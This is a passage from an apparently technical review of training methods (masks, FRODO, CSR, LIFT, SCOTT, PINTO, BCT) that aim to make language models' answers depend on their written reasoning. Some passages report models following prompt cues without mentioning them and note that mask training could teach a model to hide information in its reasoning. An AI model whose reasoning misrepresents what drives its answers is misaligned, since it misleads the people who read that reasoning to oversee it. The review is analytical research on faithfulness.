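Attention takes much more computation as texts get longer because the number of scores grows with the square of the length. In their largest experiment, Jia and colleagues allowed prompts of up to 1,024 tokens and responses of up to 10,000, which can require about 122 million scores for each head in each layer. FlashAttention, the standard software for this calculation, computes the scores in small blocks and never stores the whole table. The update mask and gradient mask did not work with FlashAttention, and the researchers found them infeasible at that scale with a 7-billion-parameter model. CoT Gradient and FACT work with FlashAttention and need less additional memory.

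The obstacle to using the update mask seems to be software. Dong and colleagues' system lets programmers define a mask in a few lines of code and skips blocks that the mask hides completely. On common types of attention, it ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention 2. *CompileMask* (2026) reports speeds up to 3.3 times higher than that system's for custom masks. Hiding one stretch of text from another is a simple pattern for such systems. The gradient mask is harder to support because it needs full attention in the forward pass and restricted attention in the backward pass.

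CASE's mask slows the model each time it answers. On ARC-Easy, Llama took 4.55 seconds per question with CASE and 3.14 seconds without it. The reinforcement learning methods require more computation during training but do not slow the finished model.

### Enforcing the route or teaching it

An answer-time mask takes effect immediately and guarantees that no answer token reads the hidden text directly. But the operator has to control how the model runs, know where the reasoning ends, and decide which parts of the prompt the answer may still read. That last decision was easy for multiple-choice questions and difficult for true-or-false ones. It would be harder still for code repair, where the answer has to reproduce most of a program from the prompt, and a model without direct access to it would first have to copy the program into its reasoning. Switching the mask off also loses most of the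 benefit, as the results for training alone show.

Training the model to use its reasoning avoids these restrictions but doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on that reasoning. The gradient mask worked on one task and failed on another, and even the best methods still let the model read the prompt directly. Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether the answer changes with the reasoning, while Jia and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning reveals a shortcut. An answer-time mask cannot make the reasoning reveal a shortcut, because the model writes its reasoning before the mask applies. If the model adopts the professor's guess in its reasoning without saying so, the masked answer will follow it.

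Neither study trained a model under a mask and then kept the mask on when the model answered. Doing both would remove the mismatch between training and use, but Mu and colleagues used the same method to teach a model to hide an instruction in a single token. CASE gives the model no incentive to hide information this way, because its fine-tuning never applies the mask. The update mask does create that incentive. In the arithmetic experiment, however, a separate model that read only the reasoning text became more certain of the answer, so at least some of the information went into readable words.

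## Experiments that alter reasoning steps and train the answer to respond

Masks and text-only predictors limit what a model can read when it answers. Other methods let the model read everything, but alter a step of its reasoning during training and train it to change its answer in response. These methods differ in which response they reward. Suppose the last step in Jessie's problem changes from "20 − 8 = 12" to "20 − 6 = 14". Some training losses are low only if the model answers 14, while others fall whenever it becomes less likely to answer 12, whatever it answers instead.

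### FRODO: altered reasoning with a matching answer

Paul and colleagues began by measuring indirect and direct effects in twelve older models. On GSM8K, replacing the reasoning with reasoning for a changed problem lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points (the indirect effect), while replacing the problem itself lowered it by 1 point (the direct effect). For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. GPT-4 tended to treat the swapped reasoning as wrong and write correct steps after it, so its low indirect effect partly reflects checking. When given reasoning from GPT-4, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5, while the chat version, which was further trained on human feedback, had effects of 1.4 and 36.7. Longer solutions also had less influence. For Llama-3-70B, the indirect effect fell from 67 points on problems with two reasoning steps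 to 38 on problems with six.

Their remedy, FRODO, divides the work between two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other gives the answer after reading both the question and the reasoning, so it can still answer from the question alone. GPT-3 supplied correct reasoning for the training questions. The researchers also prompted a language model to write counterfactual reasoning, which leads to a different answer, and irrelevant reasoning.

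The writing model learns by direct preference optimization. For correct reasoning R⁺ and incorrect reasoning R⁻, the loss is:

−ln σ(f(R⁺) − f(R⁻))

Here f measures how much more likely the model makes a text than it did before preference training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If f is the same for both texts, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If f is 2 higher for R⁺, the loss is 0.13. In a manual check of 100 texts, the share of relevant reasoning rose modestly, from 74% with ordinary fine-tuning to 77% on QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

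The answering model has three losses, which the researchers add together with weights:

- −ln p(correct answer | question, correct reasoning)
- −ln p(altered answer | question, altered reasoning)
- max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the correct answer's score after correct reasoning minus its score after altered reasoning

The second, the counterfactual loss, approaches zero in Jessie's problem only if the model answers 14 after reading that the packs cost 6 dollars. A model that ignores its reasoning cannot fit this kind of example, which CASE also used later.

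The third loss, the margin loss, is less specific. Suppose the score for 12 is 5.0 after the correct reasoning and 4.6 after the altered reasoning. The gap is 0.4, so the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero, even if the model's new answer is unrelated to the altered step. Paul and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign before the gap, which would train the opposite behaviour, but their description makes clear that they meant a minus sign.

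FRODO improved accuracy on all four of their test sets. With T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, it scored 82.1% on StrategyQA, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning. On the other three sets, the gains were between 4 and 9 points. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the model used its reasoning more, so the researchers also measured the indirect effect, using counterfactual reasoning from GPT-4:

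| Training of T5-3B | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the counterfactual loss hurt results the most, which suggests that training the model to give answers that match the altered reasoning contributed more than training it away from the correct answer. The evidence is limited. The gain on QuaRel is only 2 points, and the indirect effect is measured as a fall in accuracy, so a model that starts out more accurate can show a larger effect. Both datasets also have only two possible answers per question, so any valid change of answer is a change to the one the altered reasoning implies. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the altered reasoning from one that merely abandons its first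 choice.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies the answer from the reasoning. Paul and colleagues noticed that correct reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contains the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to copy it. The counterfactual loss does not discourage this, because a model can also copy the altered answer from the altered reasoning.

### Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization: swapping an operator

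Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) is the method behind the model that answered 28 in the Jessie example. It makes copying harder by changing an operator and leaving the printed result alone. In an early version of the paper, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, swapped one operator at random. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Causal Consistency Regularization*, the retitled third version from January 2026, extend the tests to questions that combine several documents and to short programs. In the revised method, a training step works as follows:

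1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for a training question.
2. A small editing network alters the reasoning, for example by turning "20 − 8 = 12" into "20 + 8 = 12".
3. A verifier accepts the edit only if the original reasoning was valid and the edited version is not. For programs, at least one test must now fail.
4. The model calculates its answer probabilities again, this time from the question and the edited reasoning.
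5. Training makes the correct answer more likely after the original reasoning and pushes the two sets of answer probabilities apart.

Write R for the original reasoning and R′ for the edited version. The loss is:

−ln p(correct answer | Q, R) − λ × KL(p(A | Q, R), p(A | Q, R′))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets its weight. The second term is zero if the verifier rejects the edit. Shihab and colleagues used λ = 0.5.

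The editing network is rewarded for small edits that change the model's answer probabilities the most. After training, 72% of its edits were to operators in the final step, compared with 30% of random edits. The training signal therefore comes mostly from the final step, and a model could learn to check that step while largely ignoring the earlier ones.

Their main measure, counterfactual outcome sensitivity, is the share of correctly answered questions on which an edit to the reasoning changes the answer. Any change counts. These are the revised results, in percent:

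| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | CSR, random swaps | CSR, trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 22.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 25.1 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 19.8 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 18.5 | 56.7 | 79.2 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5%. A larger λ did not help; at λ = 1, sensitivity was 78.9% and accuracy was 76.8%. The full version added 92.5% to training time, but starting the edits later in training and applying the penalty only to the last operations cut that to about 9%.

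The GSM8K figures need an independent repeat because two versions of the paper attribute the same results to different procedures. The early version reported 80.5% accuracy and 85.1% sensitivity for Llama-2-13B with single random swaps. The revision attributes both figures to the trained editor and lists only 61.2% for random swaps. Two different procedures are unlikely to match to one decimal place on both measures. The ordinary model's sensitivity also changed between versions, from 15.7% to 22.4%.

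### What the CSR theorems assume

Shihab and colleagues offer two theorems in support of the method. According to one, their edits shift the answer at least as much on average as older tests that delete part of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the edited words directly cause the answer. It also assumes that the edit contradicts the smallest part of the reasoning that is enough to determine the answer, and leaves the rest unchanged. The first assumption is false when the model ignores its reasoning, which is the problem the training is supposed to correct.

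The other theorem concerns shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from keywords in the question. According to the theorem, CSR makes the answer far more sensitive to the reasoning than to the shortcut if the edits cover more than half of the operators, λ exceeds some minimum, and the shortcut has no causal connection to the edits. The proof assumes that a shortcut has the same influence on the answer before and after an edit.

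That last assumption excludes an important case, a model that takes its answer from keywords, scans the reasoning for a false equation, and switches to another answer if it finds one. This model can do well on both parts of the loss, even though its answer still comes from the keywords on every ordinary question, where the reasoning contains no planted error. The proof doesn't show that training would avoid such a model.

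The proof also contains a mathematical mistake. It assumes that a shortcut cannot affect the divergence if it influences the answer equally after the original and edited reasoning. Suppose the probability of answering 12 is 0.90 after the original reasoning and 0.10 after the edited reasoning, with the remaining probability on a single other answer. The divergence is 1.76. If a shortcut adds 0.05 to the probability of 12 in both cases, the divergence falls to 1.61. Training might therefore discourage the shortcut somewhat, but not for the reason given, and the guarantee does not follow.

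Shihab and colleagues find that their assumptions fit some subjects poorly. They estimate that 94% of the operators their method identifies in simple arithmetic actually affect the answer, compared with 65% in clinical text and 52% in open-ended stories. Sensitivity after training is 85% for arithmetic, 67% for clinical text and 49% for stories.

### LIFT: replacing a step with an irrelevant fact

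Outside arithmetic and formal logic, there is often no operator to swap and no program that can check the result. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary et al., 2025) needs neither, because it replaces a whole step with an unrelated fact. It draws on a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums, sorted into 5,000 groups by similarity of meaning. For each step, the program finds the closest group, picks the fact in it least similar to the step, and has the model rewrite that fact in the style of the original step. The model then continues the reasoning from the replacement.

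The score for a step is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

s = ln p(A | Q, original reasoning) − ln p(A | Q, altered reasoning and its new continuation)

A score of s means the original answer has become eˢ times less likely, so a score of 0 means no effect and 0.69 means its probability has halved.

Swaroop and colleagues generated these altered texts for 1,000 questions and kept those that scored between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model had usually ignored the replacement or corrected itself, and above 8, the text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tuned the model on the texts they kept, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They gave no weight to the words up to and including the irrelevant fact, so the model learned to write the kind of continuation that followed such facts, but not the facts themselves.

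The selection removes examples of successful self-correction, and the researchers made derailment more likely for two of the three models. They generated the Qwen continuations at a temperature of 1.6, which makes word choice very random, so that the model would explore new directions instead of returning to the original answer. Some high scores may therefore come from the randomness and not from the replaced step.

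The way the method handles final answers seems to work against its aim. When a text's weight exceeds a threshold, the program adds the correct answer from the dataset to the end. This trains the model to give the correct answer after reasoning that made its original answer less likely. If the original answer was correct, this is close to an example that teaches a model to disregard its reasoning. The method never trains the model to give the answer that its altered reasoning reached.

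Even so, the scores rose in every test. Each cell shows the average score and then the accuracy, for a comparison model and for LIFT:

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71; 50% → 41% | 1.04 → 2.01; 70% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.72; 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33; 90% → 87% | 0.54 → 0.98; 97% → 95% | 0.09 → 0.45; 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12; 90% → 90% | 0.47 → 0.91; 93% → 93% | 0.03 → 0.58; 87% → 86% |

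For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, a score of 0.07 means that the original answer kept about 93% of its probability after an edit, and a score of 0.72 means that it kept about 49%. Because these scores are averages of logarithms, 0.72 could mean that every edit roughly halved the probability, or that one edit in eleven almost eliminated it and the rest had no effect. The paper also reports relative gains of up to 1,722%, mainly because the starting scores were close to zero.

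Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy for any of the three models, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the confidence intervals they report do not overlap.

The comparison model also makes the gains hard to interpret. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned it on final answers without any reasoning, which could have taught it to answer directly from the question. Part of the difference may therefore come from the comparison model depending less on its reasoning after fine-tuning. Comparing LIFT with the original models, before any fine-tuning, would settle this.

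### Sensitivity or fragility

A model that relies on its reasoning will often change its answer when someone alters a step, but so will a model that any odd sentence can disrupt. Rewarding change alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Rewards based on truncation have the same problem because they reward any shift in the answer's probability.

The CSR loss can reward a confused model more than one that follows the edited reasoning. If a model is certain of 12 before the edit, the divergence equals −ln q, where q is the probability it gives to 12 afterwards, so it doesn't matter which other answers gain probability. A model that works out 20 + 8 and gives 28 a probability of 0.99 and 12 a probability of 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand numbers, including 12, has a divergence of 6.9.

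Shihab and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that deliberately trained the model towards this kind of uncertainty after an edit, which raised the sensitivity score too but reduced accuracy more. They classify 8.7% of CSR's failures as brittleness, where an edit makes the model's answer probabilities collapse and its output degenerate. Sensitivity on GSM8K was still 72% when they replaced the strict verifier with a crude one, even though only 61% of the edits it accepted were real errors. The loss can evidently raise the score even when the edits are not reliably linked to the logic of the solution.

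The paraphrase test is the best evidence on the other side. In the early version, with Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, operator swaps changed 21.3% of the ordinary model's correct answers and harmless rewordings changed 21.8%, so that model showed no sign of responding to the operators in particular. After CSR, swaps changed 88.6% of answers and rewordings only 7.5%. The trained model therefore distinguishes a broken equation from a new phrasing, rather than being fragile in general. But a model that detects false equations and then gives an arbitrary answer would score equally well. Ruling that out would require counting how often the new answer is the one the edited step implies. The paper gives one such case, the answer of 28, but the sensitivity score counts any changed answer.

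The objection applies more strongly to LIFT, because an irrelevant fact does not imply any answer. One of its printed examples is about whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. The question states that funerals are sombre and usually do not involve dancing. Before LIFT, replacing a step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning had no measurable effect on its answer. Afterwards, each replacement made the answer about 20 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues present this as an improvement. But the question still contains everything the correct answer depends on, so the answer is just as well supported after the edit, and a careful reader would ignore the irrelevant fact.

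An experiment on LIFT's training weights gives similar evidence. Removing the training on correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.33 to 3.14 but lowered its accuracy from 87% to 39%. On StrategyQA, the score rose from 0.45 to 1.02 and accuracy fell from 91% to 60%, not far above guessing. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. Part of the effect may be that the model followed its reasoning more closely because it no longer practised giving correct answers after derailed reasoning. But a model whose answers are easily disrupted would show the same pattern, and LIFT doesn't include a test with harmless rewordings that could distinguish the two explanations.

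FRODO's counterfactual loss trains the model to give the answer that the altered reasoning implies, so it doesn't reward the model for merely becoming confused. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand numbers has a loss of 6.9, while one that gives the implied answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The model can still copy a result stated in the reasoning, but CSR's operator swaps make this harder. For arithmetic, the two ideas could be combined by changing the operator, leaving the old result in place, and training the model to give the recalculated result, which a simple program could supply. The model would then have to read the operator and the numbers, but it would also learn to follow mistakes that it might be better to correct.

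Models without this training also change their conclusions without explanation. In Han and colleagues' planted-error test, the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often diverged from the planted argument when they began their own reasoning. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often diverged later, between their reasoning and the explanation or answer that followed. Pass rates averaged 24% on programming and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics and programming, models have to fix a local error to finish the problem and tend to do so without saying so. Altered steps are also easiest to generate and check automatically in mathematics and programming.

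## Experiments that teach smaller models with counterfactual rationales

For commonsense questions, software can seldom alter a reasoning step and check it. Instead, a larger teacher model can write a full rationale for a wrong answer, and a smaller student model can learn to give that answer after reading the rationale. FRODO and CASE both train on such examples. The two studies that developed this idea for distillation are from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now very old.

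### How the answer and the rationale come apart

In ordinary distillation, a student can learn to imitate the teacher's writing style and, separately, to guess the answer from the question. The training loss adds up the errors on every word but does not require the answer to follow from the rationale. The teacher's rationales can also be flawed. *SCOTT* examines 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA and finds that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer, so relying on them would have helped a student little.

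Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, placed the teacher's rationale either before or after the answer in the training examples. All three of their small students did better with the rationale after the answer, where it cannot help the student reach the answer at test time. On CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a five-option question set, GPT-2's accuracy was 63.1% without rationales, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer and 70.9% with it after. Shuffling the rationale's words hardly mattered when it came after the answer, but cut accuracy to 34.6% when it came before. Students can therefore benefit from rationales without reasoning, although text placed before the answer still affects them.

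Student models can learn to answer correctly even from wrong rationales. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained students on questions about overlapping periods of time, pairing the right answers with either correct or deliberately wrong rationales. Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% accuracy after training on wrong rationales and 52.9% after training on correct ones. Correct rationales gave higher accuracy for a larger student and on some other datasets. The student trained on wrong rationales still cited the right fact 57% of the time, so it had not simply learned to write bad rationales.

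Student models are less able to guess the answers to mathematics problems. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on full reasoning and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The disconnect between answer and rationale is mainly a problem on questions that a student model can answer without step-by-step reasoning, and the counterfactual methods were tested on questions of this kind.

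### Contrastive decoding

SCOTT's teacher, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, receives a question with the correct answer and writes a rationale. If it always picks the most probable next word, the rationale may fit any answer. For example, when asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, it wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit.

Contrastive decoding runs the teacher twice at each word, once with the correct answer a* and once with a wrong answer a′ or no answer at all. It then picks the word t with the highest value of:

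ln P(t | a*) + ln [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

Suppose "body" has a probability of 0.30 whichever answer the teacher sees, while "bend" has a probability of 0.20 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. "Body" scores ln 0.30 + ln 1 = −1.20 and "bend" scores ln 0.20 + ln 4 = −0.22, so the teacher writes "bend". With this method, the new rationale for the strawberry example was that the spine supports the body and a person with back pain could not pick strawberries.

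Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from each version of the teacher, though their agreement was only fair:

| Decoding | Adds information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with no answer | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82% | 63% |

Even the best version's rationales failed to support the answer in more than a third of cases. The formula also favours the words of the answer itself, because "not" is much more probable when the answer is no. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rationales that state the answer more plainly.

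### One question through both kinds of training

SCOTT's student learns from two losses, added together:

- factual loss: −ln p(rationale, correct answer | question)
- counterfactual loss: −ln p(wrong answer | question, rationale for the wrong answer)

For the strawberry question, the ordinary example pairs the rationale about the spine with "no". For the counterfactual example, the teacher receives "yes" as if it were correct, and might write that picking strawberries is gentle exercise, which eases back pain. The student is trained to answer "yes" when given this rationale, but not to write the rationale itself.

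As with other counterfactual pairs, a student that ignores the rationale cannot fit both examples, so the pair gives it a reason to read.

SCOTT labels each example as factual or counterfactual to avoid confusing the student, but the labels weaken this incentive. On a yes-or-no question, the student can reverse its usual answer whenever the label is counterfactual, which brings both losses to zero without reading the rationale. The label is less useful with five options because it does not reveal which wrong answer the teacher defended.

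The main students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters, trained on CSQA, StrategyQA, the true-or-false set CREAK and the eight-option set QASC. SCOTT measures consistency by how much a rationale improves a simulator's predictions of the student's answers. Contrastive rationales generally raised this score, and the counterfactual loss raised it further, while accuracy stayed about the same. Students trained on human-written rationales were slightly more accurate but less consistent. Larger students were also more accurate and less consistent, presumably because they could answer more questions without relying on the rationale.

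In a later comparison, models trained with SCOTT were much less accurate than models trained with ordinary distillation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes SCOTT as a baseline for students trained on BIG-Bench Hard. Averaged over five test sets, Llama-2-7B scored 31.6% with SCOTT and 44.3% with ordinary distillation, and Mistral-7B scored 37.0% with SCOTT and 53.6% with ordinary distillation. SCOTT may not have had the best settings in a competitor's paper, but the gap is too large to assume that its accuracy carries over to other students and tasks.

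### Editing the student's rationale

SCOTT also tests directly whether a student's answers depend on its rationales, using CSQA and CREAK. In one test, the researchers replaced half the words in the student's own rationale at random and had it answer again. The accuracy of the student trained on human rationales fell by as little as 1.1 points on CSQA, so its answers were largely independent of its rationales. Accuracy fell more when students were trained on contrastive rationales, and adding the counterfactual loss increased the drop further.

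In the other test, the researchers replaced the student's rationale with one the teacher had written for the correct answer. Accuracy rose most for the students trained with both techniques, which shows that a better rationale improves these students' answers. However, the teacher had been given the correct answer and may have stated it in the rationale, in which case the student only had to copy it.

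### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

The same doubt applies to SCOTT's consistency score. It goes by the name of leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), but it is the plain gain in the simulator's accuracy, without the adjustment. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* defines the full score as:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking explanations + average gain on non-leaking explanations)

Take 100 explanations, of which 80 leak, meaning that they give the answer away on their own:

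| Explanations | Predicted from question alone | Predicted with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 50 | 78 | 35 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

The plain gain is 88% − 62% = 26 points. LAS is only (35 − 10)/2 = 12.5 points, because the explanations that don't give the answer away lowered the simulator's accuracy by 10 points and count for half the score.

The equal weighting makes the score noisy when one group is small. By the simulator's estimate, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3% determine half of their score. On commonsense questions, where about 85% leak, human explanations scored 14.7 and the best model's scored 10.3, each with a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. LAS did not correlate with crowd workers' ratings of the explanations, and leakage was the best predictor of a high rating.

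### PINTO

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses one model to write rationales and another to answer. GPT-NeoX, which is not trained further, writes a separate rationale for every answer option without knowing which is correct. This prevents it from deciding the answer by defending only one option. A T5 model with 220 million parameters then reads the question with each rationale and scores the options. Asked where to put leftover cake, GPT-NeoX wrote that a refrigerator stores food and that an oven bakes cakes. The T5 model chose the oven after ordinary training and the refrigerator after PINTO's training.

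PINTO's training adds a loss on corrupted rationales. Half the time the small model cannot read the rationale at all, and otherwise random words replace 30% of it. The target on these examples is a blend of the correct answer and an even spread:

target = (1 − ε) × correct answer + ε × even spread over all options

With five options and ε = 0.5, the model should give the correct option a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. It learns to be less confident without changing its answer. The correct option is still the most probable even when the rationale is missing, so training with this loss still teaches the model to find the answer in the question.

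The results fit that reading. PINTO was more accurate than ordinary training on the same rationales:

| Training of the small model | CSQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Rationales, ordinary training | 59.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 37.5% |
| PINTO | 61.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 37.8% |

PINTO's simulatability score on CSQA rose from 18.8 to 24.2, but the gains on the other three sets were below 2 points. The researchers then supplied rationales written for a different, randomly chosen question. PINTO lost 2.6 points of accuracy on CSQA, compared with 0.9 for ordinary training. This left PINTO at about 59%, the level of a model with no rationales. When the rationales were useless, the model relied on the question instead, which is sensible but means its answers were far from dependent on the rationales.

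### Distilled students since 2025

Current student models learn from much longer reasoning, and some seem to rely on it more. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and for models trained directly with reinforcement learning. The distilled models were also much less certain at the start, so many of their first answers may have been guesses. Their confidence often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole text was needed, but a last step that merely states the answer would cause the same jump.

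The smaller distilled models' reasoning was not necessarily honest, even though their answers depended on it. When a cue in the prompt changed their answers, the reasoning often moved gradually towards the cued option without mentioning the cue.

There is slight evidence that student models learn more than style. On one dataset in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a student and its teacher agreed more after distillation about which sentences they attended to most, with the rank correlation rising from 0.70 to 0.78. But most of that agreement existed before training, and attention is weak evidence of what drives an answer.

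A model's accuracy can still improve while its rationales get worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distilled a DeepSeek model into Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of reasoning steps that a judging model marked as containing a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinicians who labelled 450 steps without knowing their source found a smaller rise of about 13 percentage points. Errors increased even on questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training. Because the audit only checks whether the steps are true, it doesn't show whether the answers depend on them.

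One of its control experiments is relevant to SCOTT, whose teacher always sees the correct answer and argues towards it. The paper's own teacher wrote 4.3% of the training rationales this way, and removing them shrank the increase in errors by about a quarter.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher corrects its word probabilities along the way. The questions were about scientific papers. The researchers changed one fact in a paper so that it supported a different answer, and counted how often a student that had been right kept its old answer:

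| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, changed paper | Kept old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| With paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

The increase was largest where the student had favoured the original answer before it saw any paper. The remedy in the last row resembles SCOTT's. It pairs each question with two versions of a paper, and the student must prefer the answer that each version supports. This undid only part of the damage. The test measures whether answers depend on a source document, so it does not show whether the change came through the student's written reasoning.

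### Easier to correct or easier to mislead

People can correct a student model's answer by editing its rationale, but only if the student follows the rationale. For example, a student might say that someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, with a rationale that calls the work gentle exercise. If a person changes the rationale to say that the work means hours of bending, a student that follows it will answer "no" instead of repeating its mistake. PINTO offers some support for this kind of correction, since human-written rationales improved its accuracy on CSQA more than they improved the comparison models' accuracy.

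However, the humans who wrote those rationales knew the correct answers, and SCOTT's teacher also had access to the answers. The experiments therefore show that a student will follow a correction from someone who already knows the answer, but not that a reader could find the student's mistake from its rationale, as correction would require in practice. The same training also makes the student follow bad edits, as SCOTT's larger drops in performance with scrambled rationales show.

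Following every step would hurt the accuracy of a student like the medical one, which makes errors in half its steps. Xie and colleagues therefore train students to answer from correct rationales and to rewrite wrong ones. Models used as judges rated the rationale as supporting the student's answer 81% of the time, compared with 74% after ordinary distillation, but a rationale can support an answer that doesn't depend on it. The student must also recognise which rationales need rewriting, and Xie and colleagues concede that it struggles to do this with its own.

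A student model that follows its rationale is more useful when a person or program checks the rationale before anyone acts on the answer. Without that check, following the rationale mainly makes the student easier to mislead. To compare the benefit with the risk, researchers could have editors who don't know the answers correct a student's rationales, have others insert plausible mistakes, and measure how much accuracy rises with the corrections and falls with the mistakes. Neither SCOTT nor PINTO includes that experiment.

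## Experiments that alter the prompt and train the reasoning to stay the same

The methods described so far alter the reasoning and train the answer to change with it. Consistency training instead alters the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter and trains the model to respond as it would to the original prompt. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) applies this idea to written reasoning. Its method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), targets the influence of cues such as a user's opinion about the answer.

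### Building the training examples

Suppose Jessie's problem comes with the options A) 8, B) 12, C) 15 and D) 16. BCT turns it into a training example in three steps:

1. The model answers the plain question, reasoning its way to 12 dollars and option B.
2. The researchers pick an option at random, say C, and add a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Fine-tuning makes the reasoning and answer from the first step more probable after the prompt from the second.

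If R and A are the reasoning and answer from the clean prompt, the loss is:

−ln p(R | Q + cue) − ln p(A | Q + cue, R)

The first term trains the reasoning to ignore the cue, and the second trains the answer to ignore it. CASE's misleading-question examples use only the second term. Neither term requires the answer to depend on the reasoning, so BCT acts only on the part of the direct route that carries the cue.

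The method needs no correct labels because the model is trained to reproduce whatever it wrote without the cue, right or wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, one source of the training questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning without the cue reached the correct answer only 59% of the time. But one variant of the cue seems to need labels, because it has the user doubt a particular option, which the paper's template fills in with the correct one.

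The random choice in the second step keeps the cue uninformative. With four options, a random cue matches the training target, which is the model's clean answer, in 25% of examples, however accurate the model is. If the cue always named a wrong option, it would match the target in only about 7% of examples for a model that is right 80% of the time, and the model could lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. Its cue is right in half of the training examples, and it rewards correct answers, which does require labels. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on prompts with a wrong cue from 70% to 83%.

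### Unfaithfulness as inconsistency

In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo writes that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and picks option A. When a cue favours B, it writes instead that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. A reader of the first explanation would have predicted A for the second prompt too.

Chua and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it lets people predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which is also the idea behind the simulator test. By this definition, an explanation is unfaithful when it is inconsistent with what the model does on those inputs, so training for consistency should reduce unfaithfulness. This training doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reasoning is correct, which is useful on questions too hard for people to check.

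*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that these tests examine only outputs, so they measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model that always picked option A and wrote a new justification each time would be consistent whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion, but its reasoning would misrepresent how it chose.

Under the definition, a model can become more predictable either by ignoring the cue or by reporting its effect. If the model wrote that it was choosing B because the user favoured B, a reader could predict that it would answer differently without the user's remark. BCT trains the model only to ignore the cue.

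### The GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment

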